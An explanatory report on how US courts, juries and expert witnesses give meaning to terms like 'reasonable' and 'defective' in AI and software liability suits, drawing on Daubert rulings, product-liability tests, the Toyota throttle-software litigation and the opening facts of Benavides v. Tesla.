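# How courts and expert witnesses define technical terms in AI liability disputes

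## How an undefined word gets its meaning in a lawsuit

An AI liability dispute is a legal claim that the maker, seller or user of an AI system should pay for harm the system caused, or for breaking a promise about what it would do. Some claims rest on a statute or a contract, but many rest on tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one private party must compensate another for an injury. The key words in these laws and contracts tend to be general. A carmaker must not sell a "defective" driver-assistance system, a chatbot company must take "reasonable" care, and some recent laws put extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Legislators and judges leave such words wholly or partly undefined, often on purpose, because nobody can list in advance every way a product might hurt someone.

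The people involved in a lawsuit then have to supply the meaning. In the United States, lawyers for each side propose a definition, and expert witnesses (specialists usually paid by the parties) describe what competent engineers do. Judges decide which definitions the law allows. Jurors, who are ordinary citizens, decide whether the defendant met the standard. Most cases settle before this process ends, and a settlement is a private contract that leaves no ruling for others to follow.

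The law of negligence depends on the word "reasonable". Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The standard of care is the level of precaution a court requires, usually stated only as "reasonable care under the circumstances". Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every care. The undefined word there is "defective", though some tests for design defect also use reasonableness.

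### Questions of law and questions of fact

American courts divide disputed issues into questions of law, which the judge decides, and questions of fact, which the jury (or the trial judge, if there is no jury) decides from the evidence. For example, whether a software company owes any duty to a stranger injured by its customer is a question of law, while how fast a car was going is a question of fact. The word "reasonable" raises both kinds of question. The judge states the standard of care, and the jury decides whether the defendant met it, unless the evidence is so one-sided that sensible jurors could reach only one answer.

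Whether a question counts as law or fact affects how consistent the answers are, because appeal judges treat the two differently. They decide questions of law afresh, usually in a written opinion, and the trial courts beneath them must follow that opinion if it is published. They leave a jury's finding of fact alone if the evidence could support it. Two juries can therefore hear the same evidence about the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether its maker was careful, and both verdicts can stand.

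Judges have tried to turn "reasonable" into a fixed rule, most famously in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver at a railroad crossing who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. This gave lower courts a clear rule, but seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out might be useless or even dangerous, since a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to the car. The Court sent the question back to the jury. Judges have been wary of such rules ever since, which is a large part of why "reasonable" still has little fixed meaning.

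### Complaint, motion to dismiss and discovery

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers choose the legal claims, and therefore which undefined words will matter. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a litigator's survey of these suits, lists proposed duties that plaintiffs may allege, such as using representative training data, warning of known limitations and testing a system for the customer's particular use. Complaints are public and lawyers copy from one another's, but a complaint does not settle any legal question.

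*Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida suit over a fatal 2019 crash, shows how long the choice can stay open. The victim's family sued in state court in April 2021, and Tesla moved the case to federal court a month later. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the plaintiffs did not file their consolidated complaint until March 2024. Of its four counts, only negligent misrepresentation had negligence in its name; the others were defective design, failure to warn and defective manufacture.

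The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California), which asks the judge to end the claim before anyone hears evidence. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would create liability. At this stage the judge can settle one part of what "reasonable care" means, which is who owes it and to whom, because, as Och notes, courts decide whether a duty exists. The ruling often comes with a written opinion that other judges may find persuasive, but a trial court's opinion binds no other court. A refusal to dismiss means only that the claim could succeed if the plaintiff proves it, so whether the defendant was careless is still undecided.

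A federal judge who hears a state tort claim, as in *Benavides*, has to apply the state's law. If the state's highest court has not ruled on an issue, the judge has to predict how it would rule. State courts are free to disagree with the prediction.

In discovery, the next stage, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Och expects both sides to make use of the lack of a federal AI standard. Defendants can argue that no settled practice existed at the time and that the plaintiff is judging them with hindsight. Plaintiffs can point to the company's internal AI policies and public statements and argue that it failed to meet its own standard. Nobody settles the term's meaning during discovery. Much of the material stays confidential under court order, so a case that settles at this stage may leave later plaintiffs almost nothing to read.

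The expert reports come next, and they are where "reasonable" first gets a technical meaning. In federal court, a hired expert's report must state every opinion, the basis for it, and the expert's fee. An expert might describe how comparable developers tested their systems before release, or cite an industry standard, meaning a published or customary technical practice. The other side's lawyers then question the expert under oath, which often helps their case. In *Benavides*, Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be "speculative" to say the driver would have left his phone alone if his car had lacked Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Reports and transcripts have no legal force, but opposing lawyers in later cases will search them for contradictions.

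### Rule 702 and the Daubert ruling

Before an expert reaches the jury, the other side can ask the judge to exclude the testimony. In federal court the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the text in force since December 1, 2023, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness may qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the witness must also show the judge that, more likely than not:

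- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique lacked "general acceptance" among scientists, and most American courts adopted that test. The Supreme Court dropped it as the sole federal test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs in that case blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects, and the trial judge had excluded their experts because scientists did not generally accept their methods for proving causation. The justices held that judges must assess reliability for themselves.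 They suggested considering whether the method has been or can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges may consider other factors and need not apply every one of these. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in a partial dissent that the decision would oblige judges to become "amateur scientists".

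The plaintiffs in *Daubert* still lost when the case went back to the appeals court. According to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), the judges excluded their experts again, noting that the experts had done their research only for the litigation and had not explained their methods. Independent research is not a requirement, but an expert without it needs some other objective support.

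*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) probably matters more than *Daubert* for AI cases, because testimony about reasonable care tends to come from engineers and safety managers whose opinions have no measurable error rate. The witness in *Kumho* was a tire-failure analyst who used his own four-factor test to rule out causes other than a defect. He was prepared to blame a defect even though some of those factors pointed to improper inflation. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It held that judges must screen technical and experience-based testimony as well as scientific testimony, and that the *Daubert* factors may or may not suit a given field. It also held that experts must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that people in their field use in their work.

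An expert can still rely on experience alone, provided they explain how it leads to their conclusion. In criminal cases, courts generally allow police officers to testify as experts on drug dealers' code words. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2020), however, a federal appeals court found error where officers had interpreted terms they first encountered during that investigation and mostly had not explained how they worked them out. An engineer who testifies about what "safe" or "adequately tested" means in the trade could face the same objection.

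The 2023 amendment responded to judges who were not doing this screening. Many had left it to the jury to weigh gaps in an expert's data or in how the expert applied a method. The advisory committee that drafts the rules called those rulings "an incorrect application" in notes that the U.S. Code prints beneath the rule. The amendment also changed the last condition to curb overstatement. For example, an expert who has studied how five AI developers test their models can report what those five do, but the judge should now stop the expert from telling the jury that the whole industry does it. A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply similar screening to AI output that a party offers as evidence in its own right. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal rules committee sent the proposal back for more study in June 2026.

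The judge may not choose the better expert, so if two methods are both reliable, the jury hears both. Under the committee's 2000 notes, the party offering an expert must show that the opinion is reliable, which is a lower bar than showing that it is correct. A Daubert ruling (a judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert's opinion) therefore determines which accounts of "reasonable" the jury may hear, and the jury chooses among them. The judge records the ruling in an order, which should include findings and governs only that case.

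### Why opposite rulings can both stand

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) largely prevents appeals courts from resolving differences between Daubert rulings. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in his city's transformers. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses and on four studies of exposed people. The trial judge thought the gap between those studies and the experts' conclusion was too wide, excluded the testimony and ended the PCB claim. An appeals court reversed, saying it would review decisions to exclude testimony especially strictly.

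The U.S. Supreme Court held that appeal judges must review a decision to admit or exclude an expert for abuse of discretion, even when excluding the expert decides the whole case. Under this standard, they overturn the decision only if it was clearly outside the range of acceptable choices. The Court rejected Joiner's argument that a ruling that ends a lawsuit deserves closer review, because whether expert testimony is admissible is not the kind of factual dispute that a judge must resolve in the plaintiff's favor at that stage.

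In a dispute over a word like "reasonable," one federal judge can admit an expert's testimony about what careful AI developers do, another can exclude the same opinion from the same expert using the same method, and appeals courts can uphold both decisions. According to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, one limit on this freedom is that appeals judges decide afresh whether the trial judge used the correct legal framework. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), a trial judge held a full hearing, said he did not know enough to keep the witnesses out, and let them testify. The appeals court treated that as an error of law because he had declined to decide at all.

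Each state has its own rules of evidence, so the standards for expert testimony also vary among state courts. Most states now follow *Daubert* or something close to it. New York, Illinois and some other states keep *Frye*, and their courts typically apply its general-acceptance test only to new scientific techniques. An engineer's opinion based on experience may therefore face lighter screening there than in federal court.

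Many suits against technology companies begin in California. Its courts use a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques, and for expert opinion in general they follow the state supreme court's decision in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, a small dental-implant company claimed enormous lost profits from a university's breach of contract, and its expert calculated them by comparing the company with the industry's leading firms. The trial judge excluded the estimate as speculative, and the supreme court agreed. Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude opinions that rest on material no expert could reasonably use, on reasoning that the material does not support, or on speculation. This standard is close to the federal one, although the California justices did not adopt *Daubert* itself.

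### What an expert may not tell the jury

Federal Rule of Evidence 704 allows an expert in a civil case to give an opinion on the "ultimate issue", meaning the question that decides the verdict. Many states have a similar rule. But judges bar experts from telling the jury what the law means or what verdict it requires, because the judge instructs the jury on the law. For example, an AI safety engineer may testify that comparable developers ran a certain test, that the defendant skipped it and, in many courts, that skipping it fell below accepted engineering practice. The engineer may not testify that the defendant was negligent or that the law required the test.

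The advisory committee's note to Rule 704 gives the example of a disputed will. A lawyer should not ask a witness whether the dead person had "capacity to make a will", since the witness may have the wrong legal test in mind. The lawyer can instead ask about the underlying facts, such as whether the person understood what property they owned and who their natural heirs were.

Words that engineers and lawyers both use can confuse a jury. "Safe", "defective" and "reasonable" mean one thing in engineering and another in tort law, and a juror who hears an engineer call a design "unreasonably dangerous" can't tell which sense the engineer means. In *Torres v. County of Oakland* (1985), a federal appeals court considered whether the witness's terms had a specialized legal meaning distinct from their everyday one. The test is sensible, but judges apply it differently, and some admit phrases that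 others strike. A careful expert avoids the problem by describing engineering practice, or by teaching the jury general principles without applying them to the case. The committee's notes to Rule 702 expressly allow this second kind of testimony.

### Summary judgment, trial and appeal

Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, available when no material fact is genuinely disputed. Defendants often file for it alongside a Daubert motion, reasoning that a plaintiff who loses a necessary expert has no evidence left on that point. An earlier edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* stated that plaintiffs who lose their expert proof on a crucial issue cannot win and usually never reach a jury. In *Benavides*, the judge issued a single 98-page order in June 2025 that granted in part and denied in part Tesla's motion for summary judgment and each side's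 motion to exclude experts.

A judge can declare conduct reasonable or unreasonable at this stage only if no sensible jury could think otherwise, which is rare in a contested negligence case. Even when the judge denies the motion, the opinion identifies the evidence from which a jury could find carelessness, and later litigants build their cases around similar evidence.

At trial, the judge gives the jury the legal definition in written instructions. For negligence, the usual wording is some version of "the care that a reasonably careful person would use under like circumstances." Lawyers argue hard over additions, such as whether the judge should tell jurors that following industry custom is evidence of care but not proof of it. Whether an instruction states the law correctly is a question of law, so an appeal court can correct it and bind later trial judges to the correction. Many states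 also publish standard instructions, so successive juries in a state may hear nearly identical words. The definition of "reasonable" gets no more uniform than this, and the words are so general that they settle very few cases.

The jury then applies the judge's instructions. It may answer only a handful of questions on a form, such as whether the company was negligent, what share of the fault it bears, and how much it owes. Because jurors give no reasons, nobody outside the jury room can tell whether the missing test, a misleading advertisement or a sympathetic witness persuaded them, and other developers cannot learn from the verdict what they should do. The verdict binds only the parties. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal judge may sometimes hold a losing defendant to an earlier finding when a new plaintiff raises the identical issue, but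 judges can refuse, especially when earlier verdicts conflict. A judge who decides a case without a jury must write out findings and reasons, though these too bind only the parties.

Appeal judges decide for themselves whether the jury instructions were correct and whether a duty existed, defer to the trial judge on the experts, and uphold the verdict if a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. An opinion upholding a verdict against an AI company would therefore mean that the evidence permitted a finding of carelessness, and a second jury could find a competitor not liable for the same conduct. A published opinion does bind lower courts on points of law, but each state's highest court has the final say on that state's tort law. Och expects these courts to diverge. Some may treat a user's misuse of an AI system as breaking the chain of causation, others may call the same misuse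 foreseeable, and the answer could change from year to year.

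## "Defective": the tests inherited from product liability

Most of the rules that American courts apply to AI products come from cases about machinery, cars and chemicals. Until the 1960s, a person injured by a factory-made product usually had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless or rely on a warranty that only the direct buyer could enforce. SCOCAblog's 2026 commentary *The platform is the product* credits California Supreme Court Justice Roger Traynor with leading the effort to change this. In a 1944 opinion, Traynor argued for strict liability on the ground that manufacturers can anticipate hazards and insure against them. The court adopted the idea in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and other states followed. Whether software counts as a "product" under this rule is disputed, and the question matters most in the chatbot cases.

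The new rule made cases depend on whether a product was "defective." This is easy to judge for a manufacturing defect, such as one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes, because a jury can compare the bad bottle with the good ones. A design defect is harder to judge because the flaw is in the maker's plans and therefore in every copy of the product. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, offered a definition in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Its Restatements summarize state law and sometimes propose improvements, but they have no force until a court adopts them. Under section 402A, a product had to be in a defective condition "unreasonably dangerous" to the user, meaning more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

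### When jurors can rely on ordinary expectations

California rejected "unreasonably dangerous" as the test for a defect. In the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the plaintiff was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a construction site when the load seemed to tip. Coworkers shouted at him to jump, and falling lumber struck him as he scrambled away. His experts testified that the loader needed outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The defense experts answered that no competing loader of similar reach had outriggers, and that seat belts would trap an operator who had to get out fast. The trial judge told the jury that a design was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the defendants, ten to two.

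The justices reversed. They thought the instruction would protect a manufacturer whenever users knew a product was dangerous, and they pointed to an earlier case about a power mower with an unguarded hole that anyone could see. They also objected to the phrase "intended use" because people foreseeably use products in ways the maker did not intend.

The court replaced the old phrase with two alternative definitions for juries. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call "risk-benefit", a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors applying this test may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost,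 and what drawbacks it would have had.

*Barker* also shifted the burden of proof. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer knows far more about technical matters such as feasibility and cost than the person it injured. A trial lawyers' association objected that any weighing of costs brings negligence back in. The court replied that weighing is often unavoidable. Moving a car's fuel tank, for instance, might make it safer in one kind of crash and more dangerous in another. Unlike in negligence, the jury uses hindsight to judge the product rather than the company's conduct, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

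*Barker* did not make clear which test applies to which case, and lower courts disagreed. One upheld a consumer expectations instruction for a loading-dock plate that flew apart, reasoning that nobody would expect that to happen. Another doubted that an ordinary consumer would know what to expect of a commercial cotton picker.

In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the California Supreme Court decided when the consumer-expectations test applies and when jurors must instead weigh a design's risks and benefits. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with a skidding Datsun. The left front wheel broke loose, the floor crumpled under the pedals, and both of her ankles broke. She blamed a weak weld and the design of the frame, which she compared with the Ford Mustang's. GM's experts blamed the force of the crash and said that she had braced her legs against the floor. The trial judge let the jury use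 either test, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

The justices held that the consumer expectations test applies only when users' everyday experience of a product shows that its design fell below minimum safety. Drivers expect, for example, that a car will not explode while idling at a stoplight, but they don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed. In cases like the second, jurors must use the risk-utility test, with expert evidence about the trade-offs.

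The choice of test also determines what experts may testify about. If ordinary experience is enough to judge the design, the plaintiff may not call an expert to tell jurors what consumers expect, and the manufacturer may not call experts to defend the design's merits. The court allowed expert testimony about the expectations of a specialized group, such as the users of a professional tool, when jurors would not share that group's experience.

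GM had asked the court to abolish the consumer expectations test, arguing that it was undefinable and that consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be. The court kept the test, within these limits, and let Soule's award stand because both sides had argued the case mainly through experts. Whether the evidence could support a consumer expectations verdict is a question of law, so appeal judges can correct a trial judge who picks the wrong test.

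The California Court of Appeal has reached different results on the consumer expectations test in two airbag cases. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), a driver said an airbag had injured her when it inflated, and the court agreed that the jury should not hear the test. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), the complaint was that an airbag had failed to inflate, and the court held that the trial judge was wrong to rule the test out. The decisions can be reconciled, since most people know that an airbag should open in a frontal crash and few know how hard it should open, but a lawyer in a case about a new kind of product can cite either one.

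### The reasonable alternative design

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, moved further from consumer expectations than *Soule* had. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Consumer expectations became one factor among several. The plaintiff must prove the alternative, except when a design is "manifestly unreasonable" because it is extremely dangerous and nearly useless, such as an exploding novelty cigar. The argument for requiring an alternative is that jurors can't sensibly call a design too dangerous without knowing what else the manufacturer could have built.

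The Florida Supreme Court answered that argument at length in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015). William Aubin supervised construction sites in the early 1970s and breathed dust from joint compounds and ceiling sprays that contained Union Carbide's processed asbestos. In 2008 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. A jury assessed his damages at about $14.2 million, of which Union Carbide owed $6.6 million after the judge allowed for its share of the fault and for settlements. An intermediate appeals court threw out the judgment, partly because it thought the Third Restatement governed, but the Florida Supreme Court reinstated the judgment.

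The justices refused the new requirement for several reasons. Strict liability was meant to spare injured people from proving negligence, but section 2(b) requires them to provide negligence-like proof and a better design. Hiring engineers to develop an alternative can cost more than a small claim is worth. The justices also quoted Pennsylvania's high court, which had worried that the rule would exempt novel products that have no alternative for comparison. That concern would apply to an AI system that is the first of its kind.

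The court also disputed that the Restatement's alternative-design requirement reflected existing law. The Restatement counted Florida among the states that implicitly required an alternative design, but the Florida case it relied on was about negligence. The court cited a survey that found only three states imposing the requirement through court decisions and five by statute. The count has changed since that survey. Wisconsin's high court refused the requirement in 2001, in an opinion that *Aubin* quotes at length, but by 2015 the state's legislature had imposed a similar one by statute.

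In Florida, a plaintiff may offer a safer alternative design but does not have to, and the manufacturer may show that none existed. The justices favored the consumer expectations test partly because a manufacturer creates those expectations through its marketing, a point that became important a decade later in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They left the risk-utility test in the state's standard jury instructions, which offer both. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) reported that a Florida appeal court that year allowed a trial judge to give jurors the risk-utility test alone in a case about a complex medical device. For technical products, Florida practice may therefore end up closer to California's than *Aubin* suggests.

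### Industry custom and the cost of a precaution

Lull's experts defended its loader by saying that competitors built theirs the same way. Manufacturers often argue this, and the leading decision on how much it protects them is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) calls the case a mainstay of first-year law courses.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs liable. He said common practice is usually a fair guide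 to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts must decide for themselves what is required.

The facts were narrower than the principle. Hand noted that the industry had no settled custom on radios, since some tugs carried them and some didn't, and he concluded that the companies without them were "too slack". Lawyers quote the broad statement far more often than the narrow one. Under either statement, a software company can't end a negligence case by proving that its competitors skipped the same test.

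Hand later tried to state what makes a precaution necessary. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose from a New York pier and sank while the employee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability (P) that the barge would break away, the loss (L) if it did, and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. An owner is careless if it omits a precaution when

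B < P × L

P has to mean the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. If a camera would prevent half of a certain kind of crash, only that half counts as its benefit.

Courts elsewhere weigh the same factors without the formula. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), the California Supreme Court described reasonable care as a balance between the likelihood and gravity of harm and the burden of an effective precaution. The driver of the earthmover in that case could not see a man standing anywhere from 1 to 48 feet behind it, and the precaution was a pair of rearview mirrors. The risk-utility test for design defects uses much the same evidence. Judges seldom read the formula to jurors, and instead tell them which factors to consider and let them decide how much weight to give each one.

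### An invented example: the driver camera

Suppose a carmaker sells 400,000 cars with a driver-assistance system but no camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. The camera would cost $50 per car, or $20 million for the whole fleet. A driver looks away, the car hits someone, and the family sues. Both sides agree to value each death at $10 million and, for simplicity, to ignore injuries.

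The family's expert estimates that the camera would prevent four deaths over the life of the fleet. The company's expert estimates one.

| | Family's expert | Company's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 4 | 1 |
| Value of deaths prevented | $40 million | $10 million |
| Value per car | $100 | $25 |
| Cost per car | $50 | $50 |
| Result under the Hand formula | Careless to omit the camera | Reasonable to omit it |

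The break-even point is two prevented deaths. Even if both sides agreed on the law, the price of the camera and the value of a life, whether the design is defective would depend on an imprecise forecast of rare events. If the family's expert had counted four preventable deaths in a comparable fleet of the same size, that count would be statistically compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about one to about ten. Under Rule 702, a judge could properly find both experts' methods reliable and let the jury hear both.

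The answer also depends on the state. If jurors found the two estimates equally convincing, the family would win on the risk-utility test in California, where the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company would win in a state that follows section 2(b), where the plaintiff must prove that the camera was a reasonable alternative. In Florida, the family could argue instead that ordinary buyers expected the car to notice an inattentive driver, and the jury might not need the $20 million figure.

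### Toyota's throttle software on trial in Oklahoma

The main precedent for applying these tests to software is the litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers blamed the electronics. NASA engineers studied the throttle system for the federal safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause large, dangerous throttle openings, though they did not claim to have proved that none existed. In December 2012 Toyota agreed to settle a class action over owners' economic losses. According to slides by Koopman (2014), a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who testified against Toyota, the settlement was worth $1.6 billion and covered 2002 to 2010 models, and Toyota still denied the claims.

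*Bookout v. Toyota* went to a jury in October 2013. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, she said, the car would not stop. She pulled the parking brake, left a long skid mark and hit an embankment. She was seriously hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists Bookout and the family and estate of Schwarz as plaintiffs, with Toyota and a parts supplier, Aisan Industry, among the defendants.

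Sensors in the Camry measured the pedal's position, and a computer, rather than a cable, controlled how far to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software (the programs built into machines), had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs. He focused on one large program, called "Task X" in public because its real name was confidential. Task X calculated the throttle angle, checked for failures and triggered the emergency modes.

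In Barr's theory, a software bug or hardware fault changes a value in the computer's memory, which stops Task X from running, an event he called task death. The throttle stays at its last angle, and several of the fail-safes stop working because Task X was also responsible for them. The remaining protection would cut in only if the driver fully released the brake for about a fifth of a second, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do.

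He and Koopman supported this with evidence about the quality of the code:

- The program had more than 11,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change. EE Journal (2013), an engineering magazine, added that the main processor had no hardware to contain a memory overflow and that Toyota had used an uncertified version of a common automotive operating system.
- On cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code, a score of about 10 is workable. According to the trade article *Toyota's killer firmware*, 67 functions scored above 50, which the experts called untestable, and the function that set the throttle angle scored above 100.
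- Barr's team counted some 80,000 violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. Toyota's internal standard used only 11 of those rules, and its code broke five of them.

No statute required Toyota to follow MISRA C, a voluntary coding standard. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consulting firm, reported that Koopman was highly critical of Toyota's engineering process. It also reported an industry metric that predicts about three minor bugs and one major bug for every 30 violations. For 80,000 violations, that ratio gives roughly 2,700 major bugs, but it is an average across other programs and can't identify a specific bug in the throttle code. The firm also reported that Barr read jurors a 2007 document in which a Toyota programmer called the engine control application "spaghetti-like". That evidence was probably easier for a jury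 to use than the metric.

Some embedded-software engineers thought the standards proved much less than the plaintiffs claimed. They argued that many safe programs use global variables, and that a raw count of rule violations mixes harmless style issues with dangerous errors. In response to the NASA study, Koopman, one of the plaintiffs' experts, pointed out in his slides that the 2005 model lacked the error-detecting memory that NASA had believed it had.

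On October 24, 2013, the jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for the rights of others, which allowed punitive damages, but the parties settled confidentially before jurors could consider the amount. Oklahoma follows the Second Restatement's definition, so "defective" meant more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would contemplate. The jurors did not have to find that Toyota broke MISRA C, so it is unclear how much the coding rules influenced them.

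### The same software in federal court

That same month, Judge James Selna of the United States District Court for the Central District of California ruled on much of the same expert evidence in a Georgia case. Ida St. John had testified before her death that in 2009 her 2005 Camry took off from a stop sign outside a school when she lifted her foot from the brake, that braking did nothing, and that the car crossed the school yard and hit a brick column. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal. *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013) decided sixteen motions to exclude experts, along with Toyota's request for summary judgment.

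Selna applied Georgia's risk-utility test, which considers whether the manufacturer "acted reasonably in choosing a particular product design". That made a great deal of expert testimony relevant. He allowed evidence that Toyota had departed from coding standards, that memory corruption can cause unpredictable behavior, and that both sets of pedal and throttle signals passed through one converter, which Koopman called a single point of failure. He also admitted testimony on alternative designs, including a brake override that would close the throttle regardless of the accelerator signal, and an extra pump to keep the power brakes working.

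In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc.* (2013), in the United States District Court for the Central District of California, Judge Selna excluded the experts' most specific theory. Barr and another expert, Carl Muckenhirn, had found what they believed was a bug that could move the throttle from idle to wide open. Barr described it in a supplemental report of August 2, 2013, which Selna struck later that month. In October he barred every expert from mentioning the bug. Muckenhirn had acknowledged that it was testable, but nobody had tested it, apparently because the experts found it too late. Selna was more lenient about failures that come and go in a system too complex to test, and that the engine computer did not record. He wrote that the experts "cannot be faulted for failing to test the untestable".

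Strangely, the combined effect was that jurors could hear that the software might fail in countless unidentified ways, but not about the one failure the experts thought they had found. The rule gives a plaintiff's expert some reason to keep testimony general. One can defend the rule by arguing that a claim someone could have tested but didn't is weaker than one nobody can test, and *Daubert* does list testing first among its suggested factors.

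Selna also barred experts from telling the jury that software caused this crash, because the gap between possible causes and an actual one was too wide. He did not let Barr discuss the death of Task X specifically. Barr's theory was that the task's death freezes the throttle in its current position, but St. John's car had been standing still. The theory fit the facts in *Bookout* because that car was already moving.

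Toyota argued that the case could not proceed without an expert on causation. Selna disagreed. Georgia law did not require the plaintiff to identify the precise defect, and he predicted that the state's highest court would allow circumstantial proof of a design defect where the product leaves no trace of its failures. He reasoned that jurors who believed St. John had not touched the accelerator would necessarily be finding that the car malfunctioned. He sent the design defect and failure-to-warn claims to trial and dismissed the rest.

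Selna's order is confusing on coding standards. Toyota said that MISRA could not properly be called an "industry standard" under Georgia's test. In one footnote, Selna called this issue "a conclusion of law rather than a question of fact", which would make it his to decide. In another, he said it was a conclusion of law that the jury would have to consider. He never resolved the issue, so experts could measure Toyota's code against MISRA, but the legal weight of that comparison remained undecided.

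No jury decided *St. John*. In December 2013 Toyota and the plaintiffs' lawyers entered a settlement program covering hundreds of injury and death claims in the federal litigation, and the pending trials stopped. No appeal court reviewed either the *Bookout* verdict or Selna's predictions about Georgia law. The two cases show that a plaintiff can get to a jury, and in Oklahoma win, without naming the bug that caused a crash. Neither set a limit on global variables or complexity scores, and no court held that breaking MISRA C makes a car defective. Toyota's source code and Barr's full written report stayed under a protective order, so engineers know his findings mainly from the trial transcript and the slides he showed the jury.

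## Benavides v. Tesla: "operational design domain", "beta" and "Autopilot"

Most of the disputed words in *Benavides v. Tesla* were ones that Tesla had shown its customers in the owner's manual, on the touchscreen and in the product's name, whereas the Toyota experts had argued about code that no driver had ever seen. Judge Beth Bloom of the federal court in Miami decided which accounts of those words a jury could hear, mostly in her order of June 26, 2025.

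On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended in a T and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

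According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and its emergency brakes never engaged. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off for the rest of the drive because the driver has ignored repeated warnings. McGee would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot, on average within two and a half minutes.

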